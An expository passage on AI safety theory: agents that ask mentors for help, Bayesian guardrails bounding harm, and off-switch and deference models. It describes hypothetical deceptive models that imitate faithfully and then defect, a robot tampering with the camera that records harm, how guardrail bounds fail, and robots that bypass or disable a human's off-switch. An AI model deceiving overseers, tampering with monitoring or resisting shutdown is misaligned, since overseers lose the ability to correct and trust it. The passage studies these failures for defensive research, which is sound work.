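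Suppose one of two top models predicts that the demonstrator will lift the vase with probability 0.7 and reach around it with probability 0.3, while the other gives each action 0.5. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for lifting and 0.3 for reaching around, which add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability of 0.2. If each model gave probability 1 to a different action, the imitator would always ask. If both gave 0.7 and 0.3, it would never ask, because the models would agree, even though the demonstrator's next action would still be uncertain.

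Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. They also bound the questions. If |A| is the number of possible actions, the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because this total is finite, the probability of asking goes to 0, although the imitator may still ask infinitely often.

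They tested the imitator in a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent, and α was 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 times, and no client left. If every model starts with the same weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50, so the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. The simulation was an easy test, however, because the imitator's models were set up to include the true one.

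Another theorem shows that if a bad event is extremely unlikely when the demonstrator takes every action, it is also unlikely when the imitator is in charge, as long as the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The bound on the event's probability under the imitator falls very slowly, roughly with the cube of the logarithm of how rare the event was under the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses in their results: the true model must be in the class, and someone must choose α well without knowing w.

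### Deceptive hypotheses

A large class of models may include some that are dangerous. One of them could match the demonstrator exactly for years and then, when it would do the most damage, predict an action that the demonstrator would never take. If the models are arbitrary programs, one might do this because it simulates an agent with goals of its own. Evidence can't distinguish such a model from the true one until their predictions differ. An imitator that copied whichever model had the most weight could therefore take that disastrous action.

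But a deceptive model alone can't make the imitator act. While the true model is among the top models, the imitator's probability of taking an action without asking is never higher than the probability the true model gives that action. If the demonstrator would never sweep the vase aside, the lowest probability the top models give to sweeping is 0, however many of them give it a high one. A deceptive model can only lower these minimum probabilities, which makes the imitator ask. When the demonstrator answers, the deceptive model loses weight.

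This kind of protection requires the imitator to ask questions. It needs only one to rule out a model that suddenly predicts the wrong action with certainty, but it could need a thousand to rule out a thousand such models that go wrong at different times. Subtler models each take more questions. Suppose the demonstrator always reaches around the vase, and a deceptive model with the same initial weight as the true one assigns a probability of 0.9 to reaching around and 0.1 to sweeping. Each answer then reduces the deceptive model's weight, relative to the true model's, by only a tenth. With α = 10^−5, the imitator needs about 110 answers before it can drop the deceptive model.

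The limit on questions also depends on how much weight, w, the true model has at the start. Deceptive models might be simpler than an accurate model of a human, in which case a prior that favours short programs would give them more weight. To keep the true model in the top set, designers have to set α a few orders of magnitude below w. If describing the demonstrator takes ten more bits, w falls by a factor of about a thousand and α has to fall with it, which raises the limit on questions by a factor of about a trillion. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w a weakness of their approach. Letting the demonstrator act alone at first, as Cohen and Hutter also suggested for their agent's mentor, would usually help, but not against a model that behaves perfectly throughout that period.

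Designers also can't safely reduce the number of questions by relaxing the need for agreement. Suppose 980 of 1,000 hypotheses are deceptive and all start predicting falsely on the same input. For a learner that can still make one mistake, Sayedi and colleagues set a threshold of about 32 dissenting hypotheses. The 20 honest ones fall below it, so the learner follows the deceptive majority instead of asking.

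### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead asks when its situation is too different from any in which the mentor has already shown it what to do.

The agent moves through a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. There may be infinitely many states, some mistakes may be permanent, and nobody resets the agent. Without help, no algorithm can guarantee good results in such a world. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which.

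When the agent asks, it sees which action the mentor would take, but it never sees any rewards. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, when both start from the same state. This is stricter than testing whether the agent does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, because an agent already in Hell can pass that easier test by making no further mistakes. According to Plaut and colleagues, earlier work on asking for help, including Cohen and Hutter's, mostly either studied safety alone or used the easier test for reward. The exceptions required a finite number of states, which lets an agent eventually ask about all of them.

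An agent that never sees the same state twice has to carry lessons from one state to another. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if an agent in state s copies what the mentor would do in another state s′, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′. A doctor who knows how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can probably treat a 3.1 mm spot the same way. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a good measure of distance has to place those two spots far apart.

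At each step, an ordinary prediction algorithm proposes an action. The agent then searches its list of earlier questions for a state within distance ε of the current one where the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it takes the action. If it doesn't, it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and adds the state to its list. It also asks at random now and then, so that the prediction algorithm keeps learning.

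The proof builds this agent up through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

- Start with an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions from constant feedback. To cut down on feedback, the agent asks at random about k times in T steps and learns only from those answers. This can multiply the number of errors by T/k.
- The familiarity check then makes each remaining error almost harmless, because the mentor took the same action in a similar state. An error adds at most L·ε to the risk. With suitable choices of k and ε, the total added risk over the whole run shrinks towards 0 as T grows.
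- A single slip may still leave the agent stuck somewhere bad and cost it up to T steps of reward. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret is at most T + 1 times the total added risk, which is small enough for the average regret per step to go to 0.

The familiarity check also offers some protection against deceptive hypotheses. Even if the prediction algorithm learned to follow a deceptive policy, the agent would carry out a proposed action only if the mentor had taken the same action in a similar situation.

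Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The proof requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known and fairly simple class, but the mentor doesn't have to be optimal. Plaut and colleagues set two goals for the agent: to match the mentor's performance and to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of time steps on which it asks a question goes to 0 as T grows.

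That share can fall very slowly. Without constant factors, the formula gives about 3% of a million steps for n = 1, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. With n = 10, it would reach 1% only after 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than constant supervision when n is large. They suggest that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could greatly improve the bounds.

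The agent asks less often over time because its answered questions gradually cover the range of situations it encounters. The maximum number of questions grows with the size of that range. The agent never stops checking whether a situation is familiar, so a robot that has worked in one kitchen for years will start asking again if it moves to a different building.

But this only works if the agent measures distance correctly. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. Plaut describes a later experiment in which Czempin and colleagues (2026), from his group, tried existing detectors in CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall,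 because it had learned to go right.

The agent could ask for help at any point, and a mentor would then play the rest of the level. An ensemble method, the closest thing in the experiment to asking when several models disagree, did no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than such detectors are usually used to find. The networks in the ensemble may also not have disagreed because they had all learned to run right.

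Two much simpler rules did best. Under one, the agent asked for help when it gave even its most likely action a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer it spent on a level, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut notes that this second rule works only because running to the wrong wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help could arrive too late.

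## How does a Bayesian guardrail bound the chance of harm?

In the designs so far, the agent that acts also decides when to ask for help. A guardrail is a separate system that blocks an agent's proposed action if the estimated chance of harm is above a threshold, so the agent itself doesn't need to be cautious.

In their guardrail paper (posted 2024, revised 2025), Bengio and colleagues want this check to run every time the agent acts. Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* why tests before release are not enough. They are spot checks that can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out, and a system that recognizes a test may behave well only until the test is over.

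The guardrail has to bound the chance of harm in the true world, but it is uncertain which of its world models is true. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members are equally credible and one of whom is right. In that case, the guardrail can use the highest estimate of harm. But a guardrail may have millions of models, and some far-fetched model will predict disaster from almost any action. The guardrail therefore has to exclude the implausible models without excluding the true one.

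Harm here is a yes-or-no event, and each model gives the probability of harm for any proposed action. Developers need a source of data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work, but they don't have to list forbidden actions.

### When the data are independent

Suppose first that every observation is a fresh draw from the same fixed distribution, like cases picked at random from a large archive. For each model, the guardrail multiplies its posterior weight by the chance of harm it predicts. The model with the largest product is the cautious model. Proposition 3.3 in the paper states that, after enough data,

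true chance of harm ≤ chance of harm predicted by the cautious model.

With independent data, the true model's weight tends to 1, so it eventually stays larger than any other model's. The cautious model's weight times its predicted chance of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true model. Since the cautious model's weight is then no larger than the true model's, its predicted chance of harm must be at least as high.

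The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough, and the bound can fail without warning until there is enough. Telling similar models apart takes more data. For example, a guardrail might start with equal weights on two models of a coin, one in which it is fair and one in which it lands heads 60% of the time. If the coin is fair, the guardrail needs about 225 tosses on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the fair model.

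The proof also requires every model to predict a different distribution of observations. The coffee robot's models don't meet this condition if all its data come from counters without vases. The harmless models and the disaster model then predict the same observations, so no amount of such data would make the true model the heaviest.

The true model must also be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give an example where it isn't. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but one of the two models considered has it biased towards heads and the other has it equally biased towards tails. The odds between the models never settle but wander at random, so each model's probability is close to 1 at some times and close to 0 at others.

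Suppose the margins are 60% and 40%, and an action's chance of harm is 0.01 under the heads model and 0.9 under the tails model. Whenever heads lead by 12 or more, the heads model has the larger product, and the guardrail's estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.01. This keeps happening however much data the guardrail collects.

### When the data depend on the past

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are not independent draws, and the true model's weight may never approach 1. But this weight probably never falls very far, and the guardrail can rely on that.

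For this case, the guardrail chooses its plausible set the way Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator chooses its top models. The guardrail keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm that any model in the set predicts.

Proposition 4.5 gives the guarantee. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designers accept, and suppose that α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

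true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm predicted in the plausible set

at every step and for every action the agent might propose.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never drops below δ times its prior, by the gambler's argument used for the pessimistic agent. This bound is greater than α, and a model with a weight above α always stays in the set because the combined weight it is compared with is at most 1.

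This probability of failure covers the whole run and doesn't grow with the number of actions the guardrail checks. That property is the most valuable part of the result for lasting caution, because an agent can't weaken the bound by proposing a million actions instead of ten.

If the bound fails, however, the failure may be permanent. Bengio and colleagues show this with two models whose predictions differ only for the first observation, which is 0 or 1. The false model predicts a 1 with certainty, while the true model gives it a probability of δ. Both predict fair coin tosses from then on. If δ is 0.05 and the true model has a prior weight of 0.1, a first observation of 1 cuts its weight to about 0.0055. No later observation can raise that weight, because both models give it the same probability.

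*CIVeX* (2026), a recent verifier for language-model agents, uses a similar worst-case rule. It computes a cautious lower estimate of an action's benefit under each of several causal graphs, which are maps of what affects what, and executes the action only if none of these estimates is below zero. This rule depends on realizability too, meaning that the true graph must be one of the candidates. If it is, adding more candidates doesn't weaken the safety bound, because the action must still pass under the true graph.

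### Four models and one action

Suppose a guardrail has four models and is checking one proposed action. It keeps a model if the number in the fourth column is at least α, which is 0.05 here.

| Model | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm | Weight ÷ combined weight of this model and those above | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.222 | Yes |
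| C | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.0625 | Yes |
| D | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.04 | No |

The highest prediction in the set is 0.30, from model C. The average of all four predictions, weighted by plausibility, is 0.065. With a threshold of 0.1, a guardrail that uses the worst case blocks the action, while one that uses the average allows it.

The worst-case bound can be less cautious than the average. If α were 0.07, model C would drop out of the set and the bound would fall to 0.02. The average would still be 0.065, because it includes C and D in proportion to their weights, while the worst-case rule would exclude both. If α were 0.04 or less, the set would include D and the bound would rise to 0.90. The rule for independent data would also give 0.90, because D has the largest product of weight and harm.

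The value of α in this example gives very little protection, though it looks reasonable. To limit the chance of failure to 0.1, the designers would have to give the true model a prior weight above 0.5, before seeing any data. If its prior weight were only 0.01, α would have to be below 0.001 for the same limit. Model D would then be in the set, and the guardrail would block the action at any threshold below 0.90.

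Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that needs no plausible set. It divides the largest product of a model's posterior weight and its harm probability by δ times the true model's prior weight. With a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound in this example is 0.036/0.001 = 36, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1. Computing the plausible set gives a far tighter bound, but they note that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior weights.

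### The exploding bandit

The experiment tested both rules on a ten-armed bandit, a choice between ten slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. The problem was small enough for a computer to calculate every weight exactly. The agent could see ten yes-or-no features of each arm. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features paid, and an arm's reward was the number of paying features it had, plus random noise. The agent started with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists, so its models always included the true one.

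If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, which the paper counts as a death. The experimenters set the limit close to the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. They meant this to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. The agent favoured arms it expected to give high rewards, and the guardrail removed any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above the threshold. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm.

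The experimenters compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes. One used the bound for independent data, although the data in this experiment were not independent. Another used the bound for dependent data, and a third used the average prediction. The fourth used the true chance of an explosion, to show how a guardrail with perfect knowledge would perform.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when the threshold was 0.1. If every action has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. With low enough thresholds, the agent almost never died with the cheating guardrail and never died with the averaging one. At higher thresholds, the agent with the averaging guardrail died often and generally earned less than the agent with the cheating one.

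The guardrail for dependent data behaved very differently depending on α:

- With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and deaths were frequent. The extra risk brought in more reward up to a point. At a threshold of 0.1, early deaths began to cost more than the risky arms earned.
- With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, even at the higher thresholds. Deaths and rewards were both low. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as this.
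- With α in between, the results were similar to those of the averaging guardrail. Sometimes there were more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the opposite.

The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the worst case to the average at moderate settings. The worst-case rule's advantage is its guarantee, which applies only when α is very small. Each of the 1,024 lists had a prior weight of about 0.001, so a failure chance of 10% would require α below about 0.0001.

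In a separate run without a guardrail or explosions, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true chance of harm. For larger values of α, it held much more often than the theorem promises, but mainly because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true chance of harm of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. A designer who looked only at how often the bound held overall could therefore miss its failures on the more dangerous arms, which matter most.

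The 93% figure also shows a gap between the theorem and lasting safety. The theorem limits the chance that the guardrail ever underestimates a risk, but not the total risk from all the actions it correctly lets through. If every action carries a risk right at the threshold, keeping the total chance of harm to 1% requires a threshold of about 0.0004 over 25 steps, and about one in a hundred million over a million steps.

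### Tampering with the record of harm

A guardrail that learns from a record of past harm may learn to predict what gets recorded instead of the harm itself. For example, a camera in the coffee robot's kitchen might log every breakage. One of the guardrail's models, the real-harm model, predicts harm when something breaks. Another, the logged-harm model, predicts harm when the camera logs a breakage, and is otherwise the same.

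The two models make identical predictions while the camera works, so a million accurate log entries would not raise the probability of the real-harm model relative to the other, even if the real-harm model is true.

Now suppose the robot proposes to turn the camera to the wall. The logged-harm model predicts no harm, because nothing will appear in the log. The real-harm model predicts harm with probability 1, if it counts tampering with the camera as harm. If the real-harm model has a weight of 0.05 and the logged-harm model has a weight of 0.95, the average probability of harm is 0.05, so an averaging guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 allows the action. A worst-case guardrail with α = 0.01 has both models in its set, so it blocks the action.

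Bengio and colleagues' general result is that both models are in the plausible set at every step until the record first fails, with probability approaching 1 as α goes to 0. The guardrail can therefore reject a first act of tampering, however late it happens. Like the pessimistic agent's respect for precedent, this protection doesn't depend on anyone having seen tampering before.

The condition that the record hasn't yet failed matters because after a failure, the evidence counts against the true model. Suppose a vase breaks outside the camera's view and the log shows nothing. The logged-harm model fits the log perfectly. If the real-harm model gave a missing entry only a 1% chance, its weight relative to the logged-harm model falls by a factor of 100. Its weight drops from 0.05 to about 0.0005, and the model leaves the set. The guardrail will then let the robot turn the camera away. The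 robot need not have caused the failure, since a flat battery or a careless human label could have the same effect.

### Open problems for lasting caution

The paper ends with six open problems, beginning with excessive caution. Some simple models will fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that harmless actions cause harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting this problem by having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

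Later work has made progress on agents that learn from mentors, including the bounds that Ebtekar and Cohen prove for the Golden Handcuffs agent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff at each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, so small risks add up as they did in the bandit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary learner could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent's regret and its rate of asking can both approach 0. These results limit how much an agent loses by asking for help, but not how often a guardrail blocks harmless actions.

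*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a different guardrail. It is part of the plan for a "Scientist AI", a predictor without goals of its own, outlined in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The guardrail averages the chance of harm over all models and compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. If the average chance of harm is 0.065 with the answer and 0.01 without it, releasing the answer multiplies the odds by nearly seven. The system withholds the answer if the increase in odds reaches a set limit.

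Averaging avoids the sudden jumps that occur when a model enters or leaves the plausible set, but it loses the worst-case rule's bound on harm in the true world. The 2026 paper measures safety against the Bayesian posterior and leaves open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false in an emergency.

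The 2026 paper states that many answers that each pass the check could together cause a large increase in harm, so developers must assume or separately verify that the whole deployment is safe. Suppose each answer raises the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.1 and these increases add up. Fifty answers would then multiply the odds by about 148, turning a 0.1% chance of harm into one of about 13%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving a deployment a fixed risk budget and having each answer use part of it, but they leave the details of adaptive limits to future work.

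Defining harm is another open problem. The hope in the 2024 paper is that a system could learn to interpret a safety rule written in ordinary language and keep a range of interpretations where the wording is ambiguous. In the 2026 paper, designers can name the harmful event in words, but according to the paper, choosing a definition that holds up under optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

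A realistic guardrail would have far too many models to list, unlike the bandit, which had 1,024. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior weights and to search for cautious models. They also hope for bounds that need only partial explanations of the world, much as people imagine what could go wrong without modelling everything. Such bounds could remove the need for a single model that is right about everything.

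Bengio suggests that more computing power could tighten a system's safety bounds, because it can bring the estimated weights closer to the exact ones. But it would not add a true model that the prior left out or correct a false record of harm.

Until the estimates are exact, a small error can change the guardrail's decision. In the four-model example, suppose a neural network puts model C's weight at 0.045 instead of 0.06 and adds the difference to model A. Model C then falls just below the cut-off, the bound drops from 0.30 to 0.02, and the guardrail allows an action that it should have blocked. An agent might also learn to look for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies this danger in systems that choose the best of several candidate outputs.

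## Does the agent stop asking for the wrong reasons as it learns?

Learning from more data is the mildest kind of improvement, because it changes only how much weight the agent gives each of its world models. The agent can still stop asking for help when it should ask, if it shifts weight away from a model that correctly predicted danger.

### What learning cannot erase

The pessimistic agent's avoidance of unprecedented events depends on μ_E, a copy of the true world μ in which all reward stops once the event E happens. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict the same data, so the weight of μ_E stays at c_E times the weight of μ whatever the agent observes, as Cohen and Hutter showed.

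If the true world is among the agent's models, it gains weight on average as data come in, and μ_E gains weight along with it, so ordinary learning makes this kind of caution more secure. In the earlier worked example, the true world started at 0.01 and c_E was 1/1,024, so μ_E started at about 10^−5, or 20 times the weight that the agent could leave out of its plausible set. If the true world's weight rises to 0.5, μ_E rises to about 0.0005, which is 1,000 times that weight. The agent is most likely to drop μ_E from its plausible set early on, when the true world and μ_E both have small weights that a run of misleading observations could shrink further.

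The constant ratio also limits how sure the agent can become of the true world model. Suppose 1,000 events have never happened, and for each one there is a model like μ_E with 1/1,024 of the true model's weight. The true model can then never hold much more than half of the total weight.

The models that keep their weight eventually make the same predictions about the results of the agent's own behaviour, but they can still differ about actions it never takes. Suppose a coffee robot has only ever reached around the vase, every morning for ten years. It can predict the results of doing so very well, but its three models of what happens after a vase breaks still have weights in the ratio 6:3:1. If the vase blocked the way tomorrow, the robot would ask for help again.

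The models agree about what the mentor would achieve only while the agent keeps asking for help with a probability above some fixed minimum. Once the agent rarely asks, the models can keep disagreeing about this too.

The Golden Handcuffs agent similarly learns not to expect harm from familiar things. Ebtekar and Cohen add up the probability the agent gives, at every step of its run, to a negative reward on the next step. If the true rewards are never negative and the true environment has a prior weight of 2^−20, the expected total is at most about 14. So the agent soon stops expecting its routine to bring a negative reward on the next step. But its confidence that it will never get a negative reward can grow more slowly than any computable function.

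### When the true world is not among the models

Without realizability, more data can make an agent increasingly sure of something false.

Suppose the kitchen floor is wet on 30% of mornings. The robot has only two models, with equal weights. The "dry" model gives a 20% chance of a wet floor each morning, and the "damp" model gives 60%. Only the damp model correctly predicts that breaking the vase would be a disaster.

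Each wet morning multiplies the odds in favour of the damp model by 3 (0.6/0.2). Each dry morning multiplies the odds in favour of the dry model by 2 (0.8/0.4). Ten typical mornings include three wet ones and seven dry ones, so they favour the dry model by 2^7/3^3, or about 4.7 to 1. On a log scale, the dry model's expected gain per morning is

0.3 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.156.

After 100 mornings, 30 of them wet, the odds are nearly 6 million to 1 in favour of a false model. The warning about the vase has gone, although none of the evidence had anything to do with vases. A robot with β = 0.95 drops the damp model after about 19 mornings, and even one with β = 0.9999995 drops it after about 93. (Luck makes a large difference to the exact odds. With 35 wet mornings instead of 30, they would be only about 740 to 1, but the robot with β = 0.95 drops the model at 19 to 1.)

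Bengio and colleagues state the general rule for independent data. If the true theory is missing, the posterior settles on whichever theories have the smallest relative entropy to it. Relative entropy measures how badly a theory's probabilities fit what really happens. Here it is about 0.028 for the dry model and 0.184 for the damp one, and the difference is the 0.156 above. Robert Berk had proved a result of this kind in 1966. The rule favors models that predict common observations well, regardless of how much harm their other errors could do.

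In 2017, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found that the posterior can behave even worse than this. In some simple regression problems, a Bayesian learner with slightly wrong assumptions about noise puts its weight on needlessly complicated models instead of the best one available.

Pessimistic agents have some protection, because more than one model can contain the warning. Cohen and Hutter note that their safety theorem would hold for any class of models in which every model has a twin that predicts zero reward after E. Suppose the robot also has a twin of the dry model, identical except that a broken vase counts as a disaster. Both predict wet and dry mornings equally well, so the dry model's success keeps its twin in the plausible set.

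If the twins have enough weight, this works even when every model is wrong. If each model's twin for E has at least a fraction c of that model's weight, the twins together hold at least c/(1 + c) of the total weight until E happens. The plausible set leaves out less than 1 − β of the total weight. So if 1 − β is at most c/(1 + c), the set always contains at least one twin, and the agent won't be the first to cause E. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety guarantee would also hold if the true environment were missing from the agent's models. Their agent might then ask for help far more often than the bound allows, but it still wouldn't cause a simple enough event before a mentor did.

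However, twins predict harm only from things that have never happened. Suppose the damp model instead predicted that moisture is slowly corroding the kettle's wiring. The robot has used the kettle every day, so switching it on is not new. Once the damp model loses its weight, nothing else in the robot's beliefs makes it hesitate. In a Bayesian guardrail, the same weakness undermines the main guarantee, which is supposed to cover familiar actions as well as new ones.

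### New priors and new model classes

Developers who upgrade an agent may change its prior or its set of models along with its data. Changing the prior or the models can remove caution that new data alone would have left in place.

Because c_E is a ratio of prior weights, a new prior can change it even though data can't. Suppose each extra bit of program length halves a model's weight, and μ_E needs ten more bits than μ. Then c_E is 2^−10. If the developers then make the agent prefer simple models more strongly, so that each extra bit divides the weight by eight, the ratio drops to 2^−30, or about 10^−9. With β = 0.9999995, the agent may leave out models that together hold up to 5 × 10^−7 of the weight. The weight of μ_E is now at least 500 times smaller than this limit, even if the true world holds nearly all the remaining weight.

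The new prior may well improve the agent's predictions, and it would then score better in tests on past data. Those tests would not detect the lost caution, because μ and μ_E fit all past data equally well. For the same reason, more data cannot restore μ_E. The developers would have to raise β to compensate. In the Golden Handcuffs design, L has the same role as β. If each extra bit divided the weight by four instead of two, L would have to be roughly the square of its old value to cover the same events, so 1,000 would become a million. The limit on safety triggers would grow at least in proportion to L.

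Some other upgrades would have similar effects:

- Developers might delete models with very little weight to save memory. A model whose weight reaches zero stays at zero, so the deletion is permanent. A program that looks for redundant models would be especially likely to remove μ_E, because it makes the same predictions as μ and takes longer to describe.
- They might tighten the limits on time and memory to make the agent faster. The program for μ_E has to simulate the world and also check for E, so it may no longer fit.
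- They might add many new models. This leaves c_E unchanged if the old models keep their relative weights, but the newcomers take a share of the total. If they take nine tenths, μ_E has a tenth of its former weight, while β stays the same.

### Deference that lasts until the agent knows enough

Another approach is meant to make an agent defer without a separate rule for when to ask. The agent tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is, so it has a reason to let the person correct it.

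*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between one human and one robot. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose sweeping the vase aside is worth 1 to the owner if the vase doesn't matter and −5 if it does, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot thinks there is a 10% chance the vase matters. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9, because a rational owner will switch the robot off if the vase matters and not otherwise. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference, 0.5.

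Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, this incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. But the incentive shrinks as the robot learns. If the chance that the vase matters falls to 0.1%, the incentive is only 0.005.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the owner wrongly stops 2% of harmless actions. At a 10% chance of disaster, waiting is still much better, but the robot bypasses its owner once the chance falls below about 0.4%. At 0.1%, for example, waiting is worth about 0.979 and acting at once about 0.994. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some robots should behave like this. Their example is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

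A pessimistic agent's caution, by contrast, stays at full strength as the disaster model loses weight, until that model leaves the plausible set.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the broader difficulty "the problem of fully updated deference". An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction only while the correction would teach it something. It may eventually take in all the evidence about human wishes that it can get. It then loses that reason, even if it is still uncertain, because it can do what seems best on average across the remaining possibilities, and being switched off would prevent that.

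Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about its objective only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

### Is it a fault to defer less after learning?

One reply is that an agent that has learned what people want should defer less. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the strongest version. In its example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

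In Milli and colleagues' model, a human who knows her own preferences gives the robot an order at each step, but the order is sometimes wrong. The robot infers her preferences from her orders so far and acts on that inference. They prove that the best such robot never does worse, in expectation, than one that follows every order, and that it does better unless the human always gives the best order. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right.

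Here the agent stops asking for a good reason, as did the robot that learned from its mentor to lift the vase onto a shelf. However, the theorem covers an easy setting, in which the robot's models are correct and one step has no effect on the next, so no mistake is permanent.

The reply fails when the robot has learned the wrong thing and is confident about it. Milli and colleagues tested this by changing which features of an action the robot took into account. A robot that lacked some of the features that mattered to the human was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than if it had obeyed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and still eventually learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model. Similar logic applies to the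 twins in a pessimistic agent's model class, since extra models that turn out to be false reduce performance somewhat at first but leave the agent more willing to defer.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises the objection directly against CIRL, in which a robot and a human cooperate on a goal that only the human knows. It presents scenarios where programmers make a mistake in specifying the possible reward functions, and the robot loses its incentive to follow a shutdown command. If none of the rewards it considers would make shutdown the best choice, the robot learns nothing useful from the command, even if it is well trained and has no malicious goals.

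The mistake may also lie outside the reward. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of inferring goals from behaviour, an algorithm generally can't guarantee that the reward it learns has the same best policies as the true one unless it is also right about how actions change the world and how much the person discounts the future. Small errors in either would presumably still lead to similar policies.

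Even a robot that has learned a person's preferences perfectly may have reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that the person may know a crucial fact that the robot doesn't, and so may see that its plan would be disastrous. For example, the robot may know that its owner hates broken glass but not know, as the owner does, that there is a glass on the shelf behind the vase. Learning is therefore a good reason to defer less only if it covers the facts as well as the preferences.

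The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate between Milli and colleagues and Carey over whether these robots' treatment of shutdown as evidence about reward is desirable or a flaw. Much of the disagreement is about when the robot's models are good enough. Milli and colleagues themselves think a robot's models of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong, and they want robots to err on the side of obedience for now. But the robot's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has learned correctly, since it stops waiting for permission either way.

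### Possible repairs

A robot could test whether any of its models fits before it relies on them. Milli and colleagues give it a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each order, the robot finds the preferences that best explain that order alone, then checks whether they would have led to it. If its models include the right features, the preferences should almost always pass this check. If too many fail, the robot probably lacks a feature that matters, so it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with the right features did no worse.

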